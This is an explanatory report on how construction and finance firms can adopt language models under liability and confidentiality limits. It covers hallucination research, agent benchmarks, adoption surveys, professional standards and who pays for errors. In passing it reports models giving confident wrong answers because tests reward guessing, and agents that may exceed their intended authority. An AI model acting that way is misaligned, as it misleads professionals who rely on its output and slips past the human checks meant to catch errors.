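# Can construction and finance firms adopt large language models under their liability and confidentiality constraints?

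## What would it mean for these firms to adopt a language model?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer model trained on large amounts of text that responds to an input with text, code or tool commands. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Construction, engineering and finance firms have an obvious use for LLMs because much of their work is reading and writing documents such as specifications, contracts, loan agreements and client files. Liability and confidentiality make adoption difficult. Other people rely on these documents and can lose money or get hurt when one is wrong. Many of the documents also contain other people's information, which the firm may have no right to share with a software company. How far a firm can go depends a great deal on the task, since using an LLM to search a set of drawings for a door is very different from using it to order the door.

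### How an LLM produces an answer

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, the civil engineer Samsami describes an LLM as a statistical function fitted to text. Given a passage, it returns the continuation it estimates to be most probable. It contains no database and looks nothing up. Samsami compares it to a probability distribution fitted to old cost records, which describes what projects tend to cost without containing any of the records. Developers train the model further to follow instructions and make fewer false statements. Many products also add search or let users attach files.

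A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that its sources or the facts do not support. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next word. They proved that a model's rate of false output at this stage is at least about twice its error rate when it is used to sort valid statements from invalid ones. This minimum is low when the facts follow a pattern that makes sorting easy, as in grammar, and high when they follow none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, while it will rarely get a country's capital wrong.

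The fire rating of a particular door and the debt limit in a private loan are like a person's birthday, in that a model can't infer them from general patterns. In most cases they weren't in the model's training data either, so the firm has to supply the document that states them.

Kalai and colleagues put the rest of the blame on how developers score their models. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − L(1 − p), which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Most popular tests set L at zero, so any guess has a better expected score than "I don't know". With L at 3, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The right L depends on the use. In their example, a made-up expansion of an acronym does less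 harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. Firms that order fire doors need a very high L, but they are buying models that developers tuned largely on tests where L was zero.

The tone of an answer is a poor guide to its quality. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 142 factual questions. They asked each question once in full and once with the key reference removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became one about the tribe of "this chief". Without the reference, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of prompts. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the full questions. Three quarters of all wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might".

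In these tests, the models answered trivia and exam questions with no documents to consult and with reasoning turned down or off, so the error rates will not carry over to a firm using a current commercial model on its own files. The tendency to answer incomplete questions might still carry over. For example, a site engineer working on a building with four stairs might type "what rating does the stair door need?" without saying which stair.

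A model given the right text can make very few unsupported claims, but the rate varies a lot between models. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) measured the share of claims that the source documents did not support, excluding cases where the search step had failed. The share was 0.08% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, below the human baseline, and 13.0% for Mistral 3. Mistral 3 was also among the five most accurate models in the test, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed its high rate of unsupported claims.

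### What an agent adds

An agent is an LLM that is given tools and a goal, takes several steps, and can change records or send messages. For Samsami, the main question about an agent is what it may read and write, because its write permissions determine how far an error can spread. Ersoz, McHenry and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Agentic AI-Ready Workflows in Built Environment Organizations*, point out that whoever defines an agent's tools decides what it may do to the project record, and that no current job description in the sector assigns this authority.

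Firms can also chain agents together, which lets errors pass unnoticed from one agent to the next. For example, one agent extracts door ratings and another compiles the purchase order from them. Samsami notes that each agent may have a competent owner while nobody is in a position to notice when the second agent receives a wrong rating and treats it as correct.

*AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how often finance agents get facts wrong. It gave 230 real requests, most of them in Chinese, to 18 combinations of a model and the software that drives it. It counted a claim as hallucinated only if nothing in the agent's working record supported it and outside evidence contradicted it. Between 0.03% and 2.38% of claims were hallucinated, but the share of responses with at least one such claim ranged from 0.9%, for GPT-6 Astra, to 47.0%. Much of the gap comes from the length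 of the answers. If 1% of claims are false and the errors fall independently, a report with 50 claims has about a 40% chance of containing at least one.

Hallucinations affected 19.6% of responses to complex requests and 12.2% of responses to simple ones. In one case, an agent built on Kimi K3 reported that shares in the toy company Pop Mart had risen 16.6% since the start of the year, when the prices it had retrieved implied a fall of about 17%. The hallucination rates understate total error because the definition excludes mistakes copied faithfully from a bad source.

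### The documents and the people who rely on them

On a US building project, the architect and engineers prepare drawings and specifications. Specifications are written requirements for materials, products and workmanship. Addenda change these documents before the parties sign the contract. A request for information (RFI) is a written question from the contractor to the design team about missing or inconsistent information.

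A contract document is one that the parties have agreed is binding, rather than one supplied for information. The American Institute of Architects (AIA) publishes a standard set of general conditions for construction, known as A201. AIA's *Summary* of the form lists the documents that record the contract, including the owner-contractor agreement, the drawings and the specifications. The definition reproduced by Hanahan (2026), in *AIA*, also includes addenda issued before signing. According to AIA's *Instructions*, the agreements between owner and architect, owner and contractor, and contractor and subcontractor all adopt the same conditions by reference. A door subcontractor who has never met the owner therefore prices and builds under the same terms. Building inspectors also rely on these documents, and the people who later use the building rely on them without reading them.

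Construction firms also hold structured data, such as schedules, cost databases and building information models. Software can query the named fields in this data without interpreting prose or images. But Ersoz and colleagues found that nearly all of the sector's legal commitments are in unstructured material such as contracts, reports and minutes.

The closest equivalent in finance to the construction contract is the credit agreement between a borrower and its lenders. It contains covenants, which are promises such as keeping debt below a set multiple of earnings. Lenders use the agreement and its amendments to decide whether to lend more money or call a default. Banks and brokers also work from company filings, which investors and auditors rely on; client files, which contain identity, account and tax records; and research, which clients may trade on.

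### Two examples: a fire door and a debt covenant

A project's documents might give three fire ratings for the same door at the foot of a stair. The specification requires 60 minutes, an addendum issued during bidding raised all stair doors to 90, and the door schedule on the drawings, which nobody updated, still lists 45. Some contracts rank their documents, so that an addendum overrides a drawing. Otherwise, the contractor may have to ask which rating applies. Under A201 (AIA, 2017), a contractor who discovers that the documents depart from the building code must promptly report it to the architect as a request for information (RFI). A model can return any of the three ratings and cite a real page for it. The most useful output is probably all three, with their locations and a draft RFI.

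Suppose a bank analyst needs the debt limit in an amended credit agreement. The original text caps net debt at 4.0 times earnings. A first amendment raises the cap to 4.5 for one year, and a second lets the borrower add restructuring costs back to earnings. The borrower has net debt of $430 million, earnings of $100 million and restructuring costs of $10 million. Under the original terms, the ratio is 4.3 and the borrower is in breach. During the year of relief, a ratio of 4.3 is within the limit. When the cap returns to 4.0, the borrower complies only because the second amendment lowers the ratio to 3.9. If a model accurately quotes the original cap and definition of earnings but misses the amendments, the analyst could wrongly conclude that the borrower is in breach.

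The question about the covenant usually has one right answer, which a careful reader can find by following the amendments in order, but the question about the door may have no right answer until the architect decides.

### Liability and confidentiality

Liability means that someone must answer for an error. If the contractor installs a 45-minute door where the code requires 90, someone pays to replace it, and in a fire people could die. If the bank misreads the covenant, it may miss a default or accuse a healthy borrower of one. Software cannot take on that responsibility. Under the US licensing doctrine of responsible charge, an engineer must control the work and be able to answer for its decisions. Samsami argues that a firm whose engineer cannot answer questions about a decision has a licensing problem even where no rule mentions AI. Similarly, Ruppert, writing for FINRA, which oversees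 US brokerage firms, notes in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that FINRA's rules still apply when firms use generative AI.

A firm can breach confidentiality even when the model's answer is accurate. The data may belong to a client, as with a courthouse's security layout or a customer's account history, or to a counterparty, as with a borrower's unpublished accounts. Regulators also protect some of the data, such as a bank examiner's findings or undisclosed news that would move a share price.

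### Four levels of use

Engineers have long graded automation by how much is left to the human. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. The levels of driving automation are a later example. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels named after the user's role, from an operator who directs everything to an observer who can only watch. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

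For firms concerned about liability, it is useful to divide adoption into four levels according to who checks the model's output before anyone relies on it.

| Level of use | Fire door | Debt covenant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drafting and search | The model lists every page that mentions the door, and the engineer reads those pages | The model finds the leverage clause and its amendments, and the analyst reads them |
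| 2. Output that a named professional checks in full | The model drafts a rating and an RFI; the project engineer checks both against the documents | The model fills in the limit, dates and definitions; a named analyst traces each to the signed text |
| 3. Output relied on after sample checks | The model compiles ratings for 600 doors, and an engineer checks 30 | The model extracts covenants from 1,000 loans, and staff check 50 |
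| 4. An agent that acts on records or third parties | The agent orders the doors | The agent updates the bank's risk system and sends the borrower a notice |

At level 1, a false page reference wastes a few minutes. A missed addendum is worse, because the engineer has no reason to look for it. Level 2 resembles a senior's review of a junior's draft, and professional practice already has ways to assign blame there, provided the review happens. The review also takes time, which limits the savings.

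At level 3, a check of one item in twenty gives a rough idea of the error rate, but on average it leaves 95% of the wrong figures uncorrected. The firm is now relying on a measured error rate, so it needs one for its own model on its own documents. *AgenticFinBench* tested output that no human had corrected, and its results ranged from 0.9% to 47.0% of responses, which suggests how little a firm can assume from knowing that a product uses "an LLM". The agents it tested wrote analyses and took no action on anyone's records, whereas at level 4 an error can take effect before a person reads it. Ruppert also lists agents exceeding their intended authority among the risks.

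The confidentiality constraint applies at every level. Pasting a private credit agreement into an unapproved chatbot is as much a breach at level 1 as at level 4. An agent adds the ability to fetch more confidential files and send them somewhere. A firm could therefore sensibly allow agents on public filings while forbidding even a simple search over a client's file.

### How the two sectors differ

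Construction firms come together for one project and then disperse. Pinsent Masons' *The challenge of AI adoption in the built environment sector*, which draws on a global survey and a meeting of 40 industry leaders, describes a fragmented and local industry with stop-start work, designs that vary from project to project and margins that leave little to invest. Little of the industry's data is machine-readable, and one executive said much of the information exists only in people's heads. Over half of the organisations surveyed had an AI policy, but only 20% had one with guidelines on matters such as use, governance and safety. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, ran the survey with a software vendor and two consultancies, so it has an interest in the heavy investment it calls for. Its account of the industry's structure is harder to dispute. This structure matters for adoption because a tool tested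 on one project has to work with different partners, document formats and contract terms on the next.

A large bank employs the analyst, the lawyers and the people who test the software. Supervisors also expect it to practise model risk management, a process for listing, testing, approving and monitoring the models it relies on, so it already has validation staff who could measure an error rate before anyone moves to level 3. This process can also make approval slow. Small advisers and private lenders have no such department, so in this respect they may be more like a building contractor. The amended covenant is written in prose, like the specification for the door, so the bank's size does not make its documents easier to process.

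## How much do construction and finance firms already use language models?

In most recent surveys, a majority of construction and finance firms use some form of AI. Far fewer have made it part of routine work, and very few let it act with little human involvement. The reported share of users ranges from 27% to 86%, largely because pollsters asked different questions of different groups. Almost all asked about "AI", which includes LLMs but also cameras that detect missing hard hats and the fraud-detection models banks have used for years.

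### Construction firms are mostly running pilots

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), a professional body for people who value property and manage building costs, has run surveys about AI in construction two years in a row. In early 2025, Sawhney and Pitman's *Artificial intelligence in construction report* analysed more than 2,200 responses, nearly half of them from the UK. About 45% of respondents said their organisation used no AI on its projects, and 34% said it was running early pilots. Just under 12% reported regular use in specific processes, 1.5% reported use across several processes, and less than 1% said AI was embedded across the organisation. The remaining 7% didn't know.

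A year later, *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026* (Storey, Sawhney and Pitman, 2026) included 1,883 responses from construction. Pilots had risen to 39%, regular use to 19% and widespread or full use to about 4%, bringing the total from about 48% to 62%. The global figures for 2026 are rough because they give five regions equal weight regardless of how many people replied in each. Almost two thirds of respondents still described their organisation as unprepared or only minimally prepared for AI.

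Storey and colleagues think firms adopted AI because trials became cheaper, UK building safety rules created paperwork that suits AI, and software companies added AI features to subscriptions that firms already paid for. These added features mean a firm can start using AI without deciding to.

*Dampened Expectations* (2026) reports the results of an annual survey of US contractors by the Associated General Contractors of America, a trade association, and the software company Sage. Between 4 November and 15 December 2025, 61% of respondents said their firms "use AI or plan to increase investments in it", up from 44% a year earlier. The 61% could include firms that had no AI but planned to spend money on it. Since 45% used AI for office and administrative work, the share of actual users was probably between 45% and 61%.

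The lowest figure comes from a global survey by Bluebeam, which sells software to architects, engineers and builders. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) reported that only 27% of the professionals surveyed used AI in their operations. This is surprisingly low, because the survey focused on people who drive their firms' digital decisions. Continued use of paper may partly explain it, since 52% still used paper during design, 43% relied on physical signatures and approvals, and a model can't search a paper drawing until someone scans it.

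Small builders appear to be adopting AI too. In the first half of 2026, the Federation of Master Builders and the Chartered Institute of Building found that 57% of construction businesses were using AI more than they had a year earlier, while 22% did not use it at all, according to Designing Buildings' *Builders embrace AI as pressures mount across construction* (2026). The 57% figure shows little about how much these businesses use AI, since it would include a builder who went from one AI-written email a month to two.

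### Finance firms use more of it

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the Bank's fourth survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Of the 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies that replied, 86% used AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The figure was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, although the regulators caution that the survey's respondents and scope have changed.

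The type of AI has changed more than the number of users. Generative AI, which includes LLMs, made up 56% of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that foundation models, a similar category, made up 17% of uses. The two categories don't match exactly, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Agents have also spread quickly. Among the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed at least one and another 14% planned to within a year. Global figures are lower. *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon's account of an international survey, reports that over half of firms are experimenting with agents and around 21% are past the pilot stage. Burges Salmon suspects that most of the 21% are financial technology companies whose products have regulatory rules and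 risk limits built in.

Banks' own claims about savings are harder to assess. On 29 January 2026, Lloyds Banking Group announced alongside its financial results that generative AI had delivered around £50 million of value in 2025, and that the bank expected more than £100 million of additional value in 2026. The announcement, published in Financial IT as *Lloyds Banking Group Expects Over £100 Million in Value from Next-Generation AI* (2026), says that Lloyds deployed over 50 generative AI systems in 2025, so the average value per system was about £1 million or less. The examples are modest, such as better search in the banking app and quicker answers for customers and branch staff. "Value" is also broader than "savings", since it could include extra revenue or staff time that the bank then spent on something else, and Lloyds has an obvious reason to show investors a return.

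Most executives see no such return yet. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives across all industries in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia (*Firm Data on AI*, 2026). Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Both accounts could be accurate, because £50 million may be too small a share of a large bank's costs for an executive to notice.

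### Why the figures disagree

In early 2025, a UK government survey found that 21% of financial and real estate firms used AI. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* compares this with a figure of around 75% from the Bank of England and the FCA. The government surveyed businesses across the whole economy, where larger firms adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones, while the Bank and the FCA surveyed financial institutions. A survey of all businesses counts a two-person mortgage broker and a bank with 50,000 staff as one firm each, so its results mostly reflect small firms.

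Surveys of the property sector show the same gap. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) is based on telephone interviews with a representative sample of UK businesses between January and April. Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reports that AI use had doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%, and stood at 45% in real estate. In RICS's worldwide survey, more than three quarters of commercial property professionals reported some use. People who answer a professional body's survey probably work for larger and more organised firms than the average estate agent does.

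| Headline share | What counted | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | Using AI in operations | 1,000 design and construction professionals (Bluebeam, reported by ASCE) |
| 32% | Any use by the business | 3,503 UK businesses of all kinds (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade) |
| 61% | Using AI, or planning to invest more in it | 951 members of a US contractors' association (AGC of America) |
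| 62% | A pilot or anything beyond it | 1,883 construction professionals worldwide (Storey and colleagues) |
| 69% | "Actively" using AI | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries (Yotzov and colleagues) |
| 86% | Any AI, including older machine learning | 196 UK financial firms (Bank of England) |

A firm counted as using AI may use it very little. More than two thirds of the executives in *Firm Data on AI* used AI regularly, but their use averaged 1.5 hours a week. RICS is unusual in separating pilots from routine use, and counting only regular or wider use would cut its construction figure from 62% to about 23%.

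Question wording and the choice of respondents seem to affect the results more than the sponsor's interests do. Several of the sponsors sell software and might be expected to report high adoption, but Bluebeam, one of these vendors, published the lowest figure, 27%. A low figure can also help a vendor, because customers may conclude that they still have time to get ahead of competitors. Bluebeam reported that 94% of the respondents already using AI planned to use more of it in 2026.

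Firms' level 1 use is probably higher than they report, because the surveys probably miss a good deal of AI use that employers haven't approved. A manager answering for a whole firm can't see what a junior surveyor pastes into a personal chatbot account. Sawhney and Pitman suggest that some of the 7% who didn't know whether their organisation used AI were working with software that contained it but wasn't clearly labelled. In the 2026 survey, one respondent worried that newly qualified colleagues were already using AI and "blindly trusting it". Some of the unapproved use may breach confidentiality. RICS advises firms to use enterprise tools instead of consumer ones for client data, but most of the organisations in Pinsent Masons' survey had no detailed AI policy. Anonymous staff surveys or network logs would give a better count.

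### What firms use it for

Pollsters rarely ask who checks a model's output, so sorting the reported uses by level takes some guesswork. Most reported uses in construction appear to be level 1 (drafting and search) or level 2 (fully checked output). Among the US contractors, 45% used AI for office work, 23% for estimating, 20% for design or preconstruction, and 16% for recruitment, training and other personnel work.

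The engineering company Bechtel built an LLM tool that answers questions from its operation and maintenance manuals. Its projects can involve thousands of pages of documentation for a single piece of equipment. Another Bechtel tool breaks a design model into packages of installation work, which planners then adjust. The manual tool is level 1, and the planning tool is close to level 2 if planners check every package.

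A tool's level also depends on how people use it. The construction company Skanska has a "Safety Sidekick", modelled on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that answers workers' questions from its safety manual and US federal safety standards. Skanska built it as a search tool, but a worker who reads the answer and climbs the scaffold without opening the manual is relying on output that nobody has checked.

The survey of UK financial firms comes closest to measuring the levels directly. DIGIT reports that 80% of firms used agents for decision support, which is level 1 or 2 depending on how carefully the person checks. Some 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that could start and carry out actions with limited human involvement.

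Finance firms are less cautious than the 2% figure suggests. Nearly half of these firms have reached level 4 for at least one task, because an agent that executes actions within rules counts as level 4. The tasks are mostly safe. Office productivity and coding agents were the most common, and 16% of firms used agents for automated messages to customers. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to within a year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

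No category in these surveys corresponds to level 3, with its sample checks, so it is the hardest level to find in the data. Of the UK financial firms, 94% had a firmwide AI policy or set of principles, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. The other half would have trouble tracking the error rate that level 3 depends on.

### Do liability and confidentiality hold firms back?

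Sawhney and Pitman asked construction professionals in 2025 to pick their organisation's top three barriers to AI. Lack of skilled staff came first (46%), followed by integration with existing systems (37%), data quality and availability (30%), cost (29%) and unclear return on investment (28%). Fewer chose privacy and security (22%), and regulatory or legal uncertainty came last (11%). Taken at face value, these answers mean that liability and confidentiality are minor barriers.

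Other surveys rank confidentiality much higher. Data privacy and security was the most cited challenge, at 62%, in BuiltWorlds' *Data Reveals the Biggest Motivators and Challenges to AI Adoption in Construction*, which covers a 2025 survey by a construction technology network. Lack of expertise was cited by 58% and poor or missing data by 56%. In Bluebeam's survey, the security of shared data came first at 42%, ahead of cost and complexity at 33%.

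The difference may partly reflect experience with AI. Only 4% of BuiltWorlds' respondents said AI was not a core strategic focus for their company, whereas nearly half of the RICS respondents in 2025 had no AI. Firms that don't use AI haven't yet had to decide whether they may upload a client's drawings. Sawhney and Pitman warned in 2025 that the low-ranked barriers could grow as adoption increased, and in 2026 privacy and security rose to 30%, cost fell to 25%, and legal uncertainty barely changed. Storey and colleagues point out that publicity around the EU's AI Act may also have contributed to the rise in privacy and security concerns.

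Question wording also affects these results. In Bluebeam's survey, 69% of respondents said uncertainty over possible AI rules had affected their plans. When RICS had respondents choose three barriers from a list, 11% chose legal uncertainty. The same person could truthfully report an effect in the first survey and leave legal uncertainty out in the second, because a concern can affect a plan without being one of the three biggest obstacles to it.

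Legal uncertainty is also a poor measure of concern about liability. A contractor that knows it will have to pay for a wrong fire door has a strong reason to be careful, even though it is certain about the law. Liability may also partly explain the most common answer, a lack of skilled staff, because one reason firms need skilled staff is to check output they will be held responsible for.

*Adopting Large Language Models in the Construction Industry* (2025) reports the only survey here that asked specifically about LLMs in construction. The researchers sent 300 questionnaires to Chinese construction professionals in late 2024 and got 98 valid replies. Respondents rated 19 barriers from 1 to 5. The researchers concluded that the most critical barriers lay in the industry itself, namely gaps in knowledge, difficulty fitting LLMs into existing workflows, and data in mixed formats. They grouped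 data privacy and misuse separately, as ethical barriers.

The researchers ranked the barriers by entropy weighting, which in its standard form measures how much the ratings differ between people. For each barrier, the method divides each respondent's score by the total to get shares p₁ to pₙ, then computes the entropy E = −(1/ln n) Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. The weight is proportional to 1 − E. If all 98 people give hallucination the top score of 5, the shares are equal, E is 1 and the weight is zero. If half of them rate knowledge gaps at 1 and half at 5, that barrier gets a positive weight, despite a lower average score. The method helps find criteria that distinguish between options, but it doesn't rank barriers by severity, for which the average scores would be better evidence.

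Finance firms mention both constraints more directly. Stephenson Harwood's *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI* reports that data protection and privacy was the greatest regulatory constraint in the 2024 survey, and that 23% of firms called it a large one. The top constraints outside regulation were safety, security and robustness, followed by skills and then transparency. In 2026, 40% of respondents called information security and operational resilience major constraints on using AI from outside suppliers.

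The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes how these concerns slow projects. In late 2025, the Bank met banks and insurers in three groups. Participants reported cautious risk departments, data protection assessments that the law requires before some uses, and long contract negotiations with AI suppliers who didn't know the rules for regulated firms. They also cited a shortage of skills and, for some insurers, limited customer data. Most saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules, and they praised the existing framework. Because they were talking to their own supervisor, the praise should be discounted somewhat, but the complaints about delay are probably sincere.

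Surveys of stated barriers don't measure how much more AI respondents would use if a barrier disappeared, but comparing sectors gives a slightly better indication. Commercial property respondents cited regulatory or legal uncertainty more often than construction respondents did, yet 29% of them reported regular use of AI, against 19% in construction. Pilots were equally common in both. Storey and colleagues attribute the difference to earlier AI features in property software, steadier income, and differences in data. A property firm keeps its portfolio data in one place for years, while a construction firm starts again with each project and collects data from many companies. Finance reports the most AI use of all, despite stricter supervision than either sector. Legal and privacy concerns are therefore unlikely to be the main reason construction firms stay at the pilot stage; skills shortages,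 fragmented data and thin margins explain it better.

Liability and confidentiality seem to influence what firms let a model do more than whether they adopt one. Firms use AI most for office work and decision support, and least where a mistake would move money or go straight to a customer. This could be because firms worry about paying for errors or because office work is easier for the models, and the surveys can't separate the two explanations. A better test would compare the same task at similar firms whose contracts or insurance policies make different parties pay for errors.

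## Who pays when a model's output is wrong?

The firm that used the model usually pays first. It can then try to recover the money from anyone else at fault, but it will rarely get much from the model's developer. The firm's insurer may cover the loss, but since January 2026 US insurers have had standard wording that excludes claims involving generative AI from the general liability policies that builders carry.

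### Following the fire door

Suppose that in the earlier stair door example, the addendum's 90-minute rating matches the building code and overrides the other documents. Someone asks an LLM for the rating, gets the outdated 45-minute rating with a real page reference, and passes it on. The contractor installs 40 doors with that rating before a building inspector rejects them.

If the contractor's own engineer asked the question while preparing the order, the contractor pays. It agreed to build what the contract documents require, and it broke that promise, however careful it was. The door supplier delivered what the contractor ordered and owes nothing. The architect may have approved the product data without noticing the 45, but under the AIA's A201 conditions, approval doesn't excuse a departure from the documents unless the contractor pointed it out and the architect accepted it in writing.

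If the architect's model made the error, for example in a reply to an RFI, the contractor built what the architect told it to build. Since *United States v. Spearin* (1918), US courts have generally held that an owner who supplies drawings and specifications impliedly promises that they are adequate. The contractor can therefore charge the owner for new doors, and the owner can claim against the architect, though perhaps not for the full amount. Suppose replacing the doors costs $120,000, of which $16,000 is the extra price of 90-minute doors. The owner would have paid that $16,000 anyway had the architect given the right rating, so courts usually leave it with the owner and reduce the claim to $104,000.

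The contractor loses some of this protection if it knew about the problem. A201 requires the contractor to report conflicts it discovers and makes it responsible for work it knows is illegal. A good search tool could therefore increase a contractor's duties. If the contractor's model listed all three ratings and nobody raised the conflict, the owner could argue that the contractor had discovered it.

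If the doors fail in a fire, injured people can sue the owner, the architect and the contractor even if they have no contract with any of them. A court may then divide the damages according to fault.

### When a wrong answer is negligent

A wrong rating alone doesn't make the architect liable to the owner. In a negligence claim, the owner has to show that the architect owed it a duty, breached that duty and thereby caused a loss. Courts judge the breach against the professional standard of care, the skill and care that competent architects ordinarily use in similar circumstances. The owner usually needs another architect to testify about what a competent one would have done.

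In this example the testimony would be easy to find, because competent architects check the addenda before answering a question about a rating. Frantz Ward's *AI Is Already on Your Project. Your Contract Doesn’t Know It* (2026) argues that the AIA's contracts don't define how much human review a model's output needs, but that any professional standard of care requires independent judgment. The law firm expects the human party to be liable for faulty design documents whether or not AI produced the error.

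The owner could have to pay for a subtler mistake. If the model misread a badly scanned table, and a competent architect checking it with ordinary care would have misread it too, the architect may not have been negligent. The owner would still have to pay the contractor. Professionals promise reasonable care rather than perfect drawings, and owners have always borne some of the cost of errors made without carelessness.

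The standard also shifts as practice changes. If most firms start using a model to compare drawings with addenda, an architect who doesn't use one and misses a conflict it would have caught may eventually look careless.

### What a signature commits the professional to

When US engineers sign and seal their work, they declare that they were in responsible charge of it. NCEES, the national council of engineering and surveying licensing boards, publishes a *Model Law* that states may adopt. The 2023 edition defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of the work. Samsami reports that the 2025 edition also calls for full professional knowledge of the work, and that it does not mention AI.

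Engineers have a duty to supervise the work they seal, and breaching it is separate from negligence. A licensing board can reprimand or fine an engineer for the breach even if the work was correct and nobody lost money. In a lawsuit, the seal makes it very hard for the engineer to argue that the software was responsible.

North Carolina's licensing board for engineers and surveyors applies this to AI in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). The guidelines require engineers to oversee all the data that goes into a model and to be able to reproduce its output without any AI program. Engineers should give the model only data they have verified as accurate and complete, keep records of inputs and outputs, and not use AI for work in which they have no established competence. These rules are easy to meet for the fire door, since an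 engineer can open the addendum and read the rating. They are harder to meet for a design option that a model picked out of 10,000, because the engineer may have no practical way to reach it independently.

Even a full check at the end may not be enough. According to *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers, the engineer in charge takes part from conception to completion, and reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them doesn't meet the definition. This is a problem for level 2 use, in which a named professional checks a model's finished draft. An engineer who sets the task, chooses the sources, makes the decisions and then checks the draft is probably in responsible charge, but one who only reads a model's complete calculation may not be, even if they read it carefully.

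Similarly, *Policy Statement 573* (2024) from the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) holds that AI "cannot be held accountable" and cannot replace the judgment of a licensed engineer. The policy has no legal force of its own, but an expert witness could cite it as evidence of what engineers expect of each other. In a later article, ASCE (2025) warned that relying too heavily on AI may tempt engineers to work beyond their technical competence. Architects, who usually set door ratings, have their own licensing boards. Those boards' national council adopted a position on AI in 2024, according to Building Enclosure's *NCARB’s Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture*.

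### The RICS standard

RICS, the surveyors' body, has the most detailed professional rules. Its standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), has bound RICS members and regulated firms worldwide since 9 March 2026. It applies whenever a model's output has a "material impact" on a surveying service. This includes cases where a surveyor relies on a model's summary of documents when writing a report, so the standard covers some level 1 use.

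For each such output, a surveyor must decide whether it is reliable enough for its purpose and record the decision in writing. The record must set out the assumptions, the main concerns and whether anything could reduce those concerns. A named, qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise the record and accept responsibility for the output's use. Firms must tell clients in advance when they will use AI and for what purpose. Their terms of engagement must cover how a client can seek redress, whether the client can opt out and, if the information is available, how far the firm's professional indemnity insurance covers AI.

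RICS makes an exception for automated or high-volume work, where firms generally don't need a written decision on every output but must instead check random samples at regular intervals. This permits level 3 use, but the firm remains accountable for each output. A surveying firm could check 50 of 1,000 lease dates extracted by a model, but it would still be accountable for any error in the other 950. North Carolina's guidelines contain no such exception. They call for complete oversight of the inputs and direct involvement in reviewing the final product, which would be hard to reconcile with sealing a schedule of 600 fire doors after checking 30.

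These rules may affect lawsuits as well as discipline, since RICS expects judges to consider its standards. A client who lost money on a bad valuation could point to a missing reliability record, which is much easier to prove than poor judgment. The law firm CMS says in *RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors* (CMS, 2026) that the standard also matters to professional indemnity insurers and brokers.

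### What the software vendor owes

The architect might try to recover the $104,000 from the model's developer, but vendors' standard terms make that difficult. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms for business customers did not promise accurate output and left customers to check it. They also capped most claims at the fees the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Under that cap, an architecture firm that spent $12,000 a year could recover at most $12,000, and only if the disclaimers did not defeat its claim.

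Both companies promised to indemnify business customers against certain intellectual property claims, which means paying for their defence and any resulting award. If a publisher sued an architect because a model had copied its text into a specification, the vendor might cover these costs. The vendor owed no similar help if the model had picked the wrong fire rating.

Many firms buy a construction product built on one of these models, which adds another company and its terms. Large customers may be able to negotiate a higher liability cap. The RICS standard requires firms to ask a supplier in writing about the type and extent of its liability, and to list any missing information in a risk register. The firm then learns about the cap before a loss, though this doesn't help it recover any money.

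An injured person may have a better claim because they haven't agreed to the vendor's terms. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets people claim for injuries caused by defective software. It doesn't compensate a business for purely financial loss, so it could help someone hurt in the fire but wouldn't cover the cost of the owner's new doors. The injured person would also have to show that the software was defective, which is harder when the vendor instructed users to check every answer.

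### AI clauses in construction contracts

Standard construction contracts mostly allocate losses from a model's errors without mentioning AI. The law firm Frantz Ward wrote in April 2026 that the American Institute of Architects' contracts assume licensed professionals make the decisions and don't clearly divide responsibility between the project team and a software provider. The firm's lawyers expect the party that chose a faulty tool to bear the loss, and think the parties should share it if they chose the tool together.

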